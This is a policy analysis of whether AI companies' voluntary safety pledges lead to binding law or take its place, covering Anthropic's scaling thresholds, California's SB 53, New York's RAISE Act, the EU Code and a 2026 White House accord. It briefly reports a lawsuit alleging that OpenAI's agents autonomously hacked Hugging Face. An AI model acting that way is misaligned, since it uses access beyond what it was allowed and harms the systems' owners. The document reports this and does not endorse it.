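The narrow reading of the revision clause is better, because on the broad reading no company could break paragraph IV as long as it explained itself first. On the narrow reading, Anthropic's framework has fallen short of the paragraph since February 2026. This is a failure of the written policy rather than of conduct. Anthropic's conduct would breach the paragraph only if the company went ahead with a model whose risks it judged intolerable, and it has not said that it has done so.

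### What happens when a company reaches a threshold?

Under version 3.4, for example, a model meets Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling progress is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

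On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

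Anthropic does not have to stop when the threshold is met. At this level, it plans to do security research, keep comprehensive internal logs, assess alignment, improve red-teaming and produce Risk Reports. The tougher standard, a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe, is only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic would have to delay if it had clear evidence that it was in the lead, or that every comparable rival had strong safety measures.

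The announcement offers some support for the change of policy. Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare the threshold met, before it judged that any released model had reached it. It would have been much less likely to do that if the declaration could have halted its work. The public probably got an earlier warning than it would have under the old policy, but no guarantee that the warning would lead to any action.

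### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, concluded in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and graded the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. (OpenAI has a C in the results table and a C+ in the text, for the same score of 2.28 out of 4.3.) Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

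The Seoul commitments are one of the 37 indicators, but the reviewers graded whole areas, so the commitments have no grade of their own. The entry records only whether a company signed, whether it has published a framework, and how far it has put the framework into practice. It does not reflect the loss of the pause commitment, which is about the most important change a signatory could make. The reviewers discussed that loss under safety frameworks, where Anthropic still got the highest grade, a B-.

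The grades warrant caution. The institute organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and it chose the panel, which includes the founders of two advocacy groups. The institute says it selected reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One indicator, whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, measures agreement with a policy position more than safety practice.

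The method also makes the grades hard to check. Reviewers weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and not all of them graded every area. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies say.

These objections weaken the letter grades more than the finding on pause pledges, which readers can check by comparing versions of the frameworks. But "weakened or voided" covers quite different changes. Anthropic deleted its general pause commitment, while OpenAI kept a provision for halting development and allowed itself to relax its safeguards.

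## Do pledges lead to law or take its place?

The best evidence that pledges lead to law is that California, New York and the European Union have written into law the safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. But the Trump administration twice chose voluntary arrangements over binding ones in 2026, which is the best evidence that pledges take the place of law. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, asked whether the first White House commitments would lead to regulation or block it. They could do both, because a pledge can shape a law's content without making a government more willing to pass one.

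### The stepping-stone claim

According to the stepping-stone claim, voluntary commitments make later binding law more likely or better. It rests on three premises:

1. Pledges lead companies to develop practices that work.
2. Lawmakers copy those practices because companies have shown they are feasible.
3. Companies that already follow the practices resist the law less.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of safety frameworks and later joined Anthropic, argued in detail that pledges could lead to law. If-then commitments, like the safety frameworks, tie safeguards to capabilities. Karnofsky saw them as prototypes for regulation. He expected companies to publish and test them for a year or two, after which industry standards and outside audits would develop. Regulators could then write rules based on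 what had proved practical, perhaps as soon as about two years after he wrote the paper.

Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect pledges to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and that developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would set for themselves.

Other supporters also wanted law. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit he directs, covered them in its *AI Safety Newsletter #36* under the headline "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient". These supporters agree with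 the critics that pledges are not enough, but disagree about whether pledges help bring about regulation.

Pledges can also lead to law through the courts, without a legislature. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, a developer that skips the tests could be liable even though no statute requires them. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, which is a serious drawback if the harm is a catastrophe.

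### The substitution claim

According to the substitution claim, voluntary commitments delay, weaken or replace binding law. It also has three premises:

1. A visible pledge makes the public and politicians feel less need for a law.
2. Companies and sympathetic officials cite the pledge when they oppose bills.
3. Any law that does pass copies the weak standard that companies set for themselves.

After the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, a group of participants wrote an open letter calling for "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures" (Fortune, 2024). They also objected to the large role AI companies played in shaping the regulation of their own industry. In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, Cofone (2026) argues that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems.

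Lawmakers would copy the pledges under either claim, so the copying alone can't settle the dispute. The answer depends on how good the copied standard is and whether a stronger law would have passed without the pledges.

### What did lawmakers copy?

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
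| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; companies that sign the Code give regulators a safety framework | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

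California's law is the clearest case. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Its full duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

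SB 53 goes further than the Seoul promise to publish a framework, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The law also sets a deadline, which the White House commitments did not. Developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Google's three-week delay in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would be much harder to defend under that rule.

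SB 53 also keeps a weakness of the pledges by letting companies rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish any material change and a short reason for it within 30 days. Anthropic met that condition when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. The company also says it meets the new legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. This seems to let a company promise less in the document it offers regulators than in the policy it advertises, though SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

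The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the cuts:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm.
- Developers no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. They give the state a confidential summary instead.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.

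A $1 million fine is small for these companies. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, 30,000 times as much.

SB 53 is hard to judge so far because there has been little enforcement. Only the attorney general can sue for its penalties. A class action over OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face appears to cite SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The suit's main allegation is a violation of California's computer fraud law.

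The EU Code goes further than the two state laws in one respect. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if its severe risks are acceptable. This is the closest any of the three comes to the Seoul pause commitment, although each company still writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the duties in the AI Act apply either way.

### Did the pledges bring these laws about?

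The EU would have an AI law even without the pledges. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments, and EU governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced their Seoul commitments. The pledges probably did influence the Code, which was written under the Act and came a year later.

The case that pledges influenced law is stronger in California. Karnofsky's plan put industry standards and outside audits before legislation, but SB 53 became law only a year after his paper, when that stage had not really begun. Lawmakers therefore copied a practice that was common among the leading companies but that nobody had shown to be effective. The median framework had scored 18% in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues.

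In February 2026, Anthropic said the principles behind its Responsible Scaling Policy and similar policies had helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. But it had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. That mostly did not happen, nor did federal action on safety follow.

Anthropic has an interest in both parts of this account, since the first gives it credit and the second helps justify dropping its pause commitment. The first part is still plausible, because all three sets of rules require or rely on the kind of document that Anthropic published first. This is evidence that pledges affected the content of the laws, but it does not show that they caused lawmakers to act.

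### Did companies resist less?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, but Newsom vetoed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors and incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30% for later violations.

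OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although they had signed the Seoul commitments only months before. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying it would formalize practices that the company and many of its competitors already followed. So companies resist a law less when it requires what they already do, which is a limited form of the stepping-stone claim's third premise. Such a law can still be worth having, because it adds penalties and covers companies that never made a pledge, but companies' existing practices limit how much it can require.

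The debate over SB 1047 is weak evidence that companies use their pledges to defeat bills. OpenAI's main public argument was that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate frontier models. Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for low-risk purposes. Neither argument depended on voluntary commitments.

The veto may also best explain why SB 53 was weaker. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047 and needed a bill that the governor would sign. He could use the existing frameworks as a ready-made compromise. The frameworks took the place of a stronger law if SB 1047 could eventually have passed, but they were a stepping stone if the alternative was no law. The latter seems more likely for 2025 because the same governor was still in office.

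### What happened in Washington?

The federal record better fits the claim that pledges take the place of law. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models to the government for assessment up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners. The order is voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026). The article warns that treating voluntary rules as a permanent solution could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

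On 29 September 2026, a year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note. Its four points fit on one page. The companies promise to:

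- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment
- give oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking or misusing other systems
- have outside evaluators assess them
- have an independent board committee review internal reports on their controls.

The promises on evaluators and board oversight improve on the 2023 commitments, which did not say who would check the companies. But the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the pact "morally binding". The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation replaced them, but the new pact refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

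People who supported the pact disagreed about what it was for. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as treating the matter as settled. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

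The libertarian Cato Institute also liked the voluntary approach. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the pact a positive step in many ways because it sets out a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

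None of this proves that the pact prevented a law. Trump already opposed federal legislation, and Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said lawmakers had not acted on an earlier set of AI proposals because technology had made the proposals obsolete and consensus was elusive. He did not say that the companies had the problem under control. The administration probably wanted a voluntary pact because it did not want a law. The pact could still make a future law less likely, because opponents could cite it.

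### Do the companies want binding rules?

Some companies asked for regulation in autumn 2026, which would be odd if they were using pledges to avoid it. Two weeks before signing the pact, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes several other proposals from the same period. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a US-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that US brokers must join by law. Elon Musk wanted rival companies to test each other's models before release, which would not necessarily involve any law. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training.

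Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and compliance staff that a start-up cannot. But lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California largely did with its $500 million revenue threshold.

It is harder to rule out a different kind of capture, in which large companies support a law because it requires little more than they already do. This is the third premise of the substitution claim. A requirement for outside evaluation could become that sort of law. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht's publication, The Deep View, that evaluators can't change companies' behavior on their own. They also need measurement standards, a way to tell others about failed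 checks, and a rule that companies must fix the problems found. A company's position on those parts of a bill is better evidence of its intentions than its position on evaluation in general.

### What happened in other industries?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested the first premise of the substitution claim. They ran survey experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental rules. Participants read about companies' voluntary environmental programs, and the researchers varied the details. Even fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

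This is better evidence of cause and effect than anything from the AI commitments, because the researchers controlled what people read. But they measured attitudes toward environmental programs, and a drop in support for regulation doesn't always stop a law. The effect may also be weaker for AI, because important developers still haven't signed the pledges and several chief executives who did have said publicly that more is needed.

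In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined whether pledges improve conduct. American chemical companies had set up the Responsible Care program in 1989, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but the program had no explicit sanctions for those that did not. King and Lenox used emissions data from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

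That counts against the first premise of the stepping-stone claim, and the AI commitments share Responsible Care's main weakness, a lack of sanctions. The comparison is imperfect because companies that joined Responsible Care may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture. AI companies also face closer public attention than most chemical plants. King and Lenox could compare members with nonmembers only because a 1986 law required plants to report their toxic emissions. AI has no equivalent measure of safety, so a similar failure would be harder to detect. Even a weak disclosure law such as SB 53 could help.

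Aviation and nuclear power are more encouraging precedents. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) finds that industry groups were key to improving safety in both. Wildeford adds that airlines' early voluntary standards later became the basis for federal rules. But in both industries, the voluntary groups came to work alongside regulators that could ground aircraft or shut down reactors. American AI companies face no federal regulator with comparable power over their models. Aviation also had decades to turn its practices into law, and Wildeford doubts that AI will have as long.
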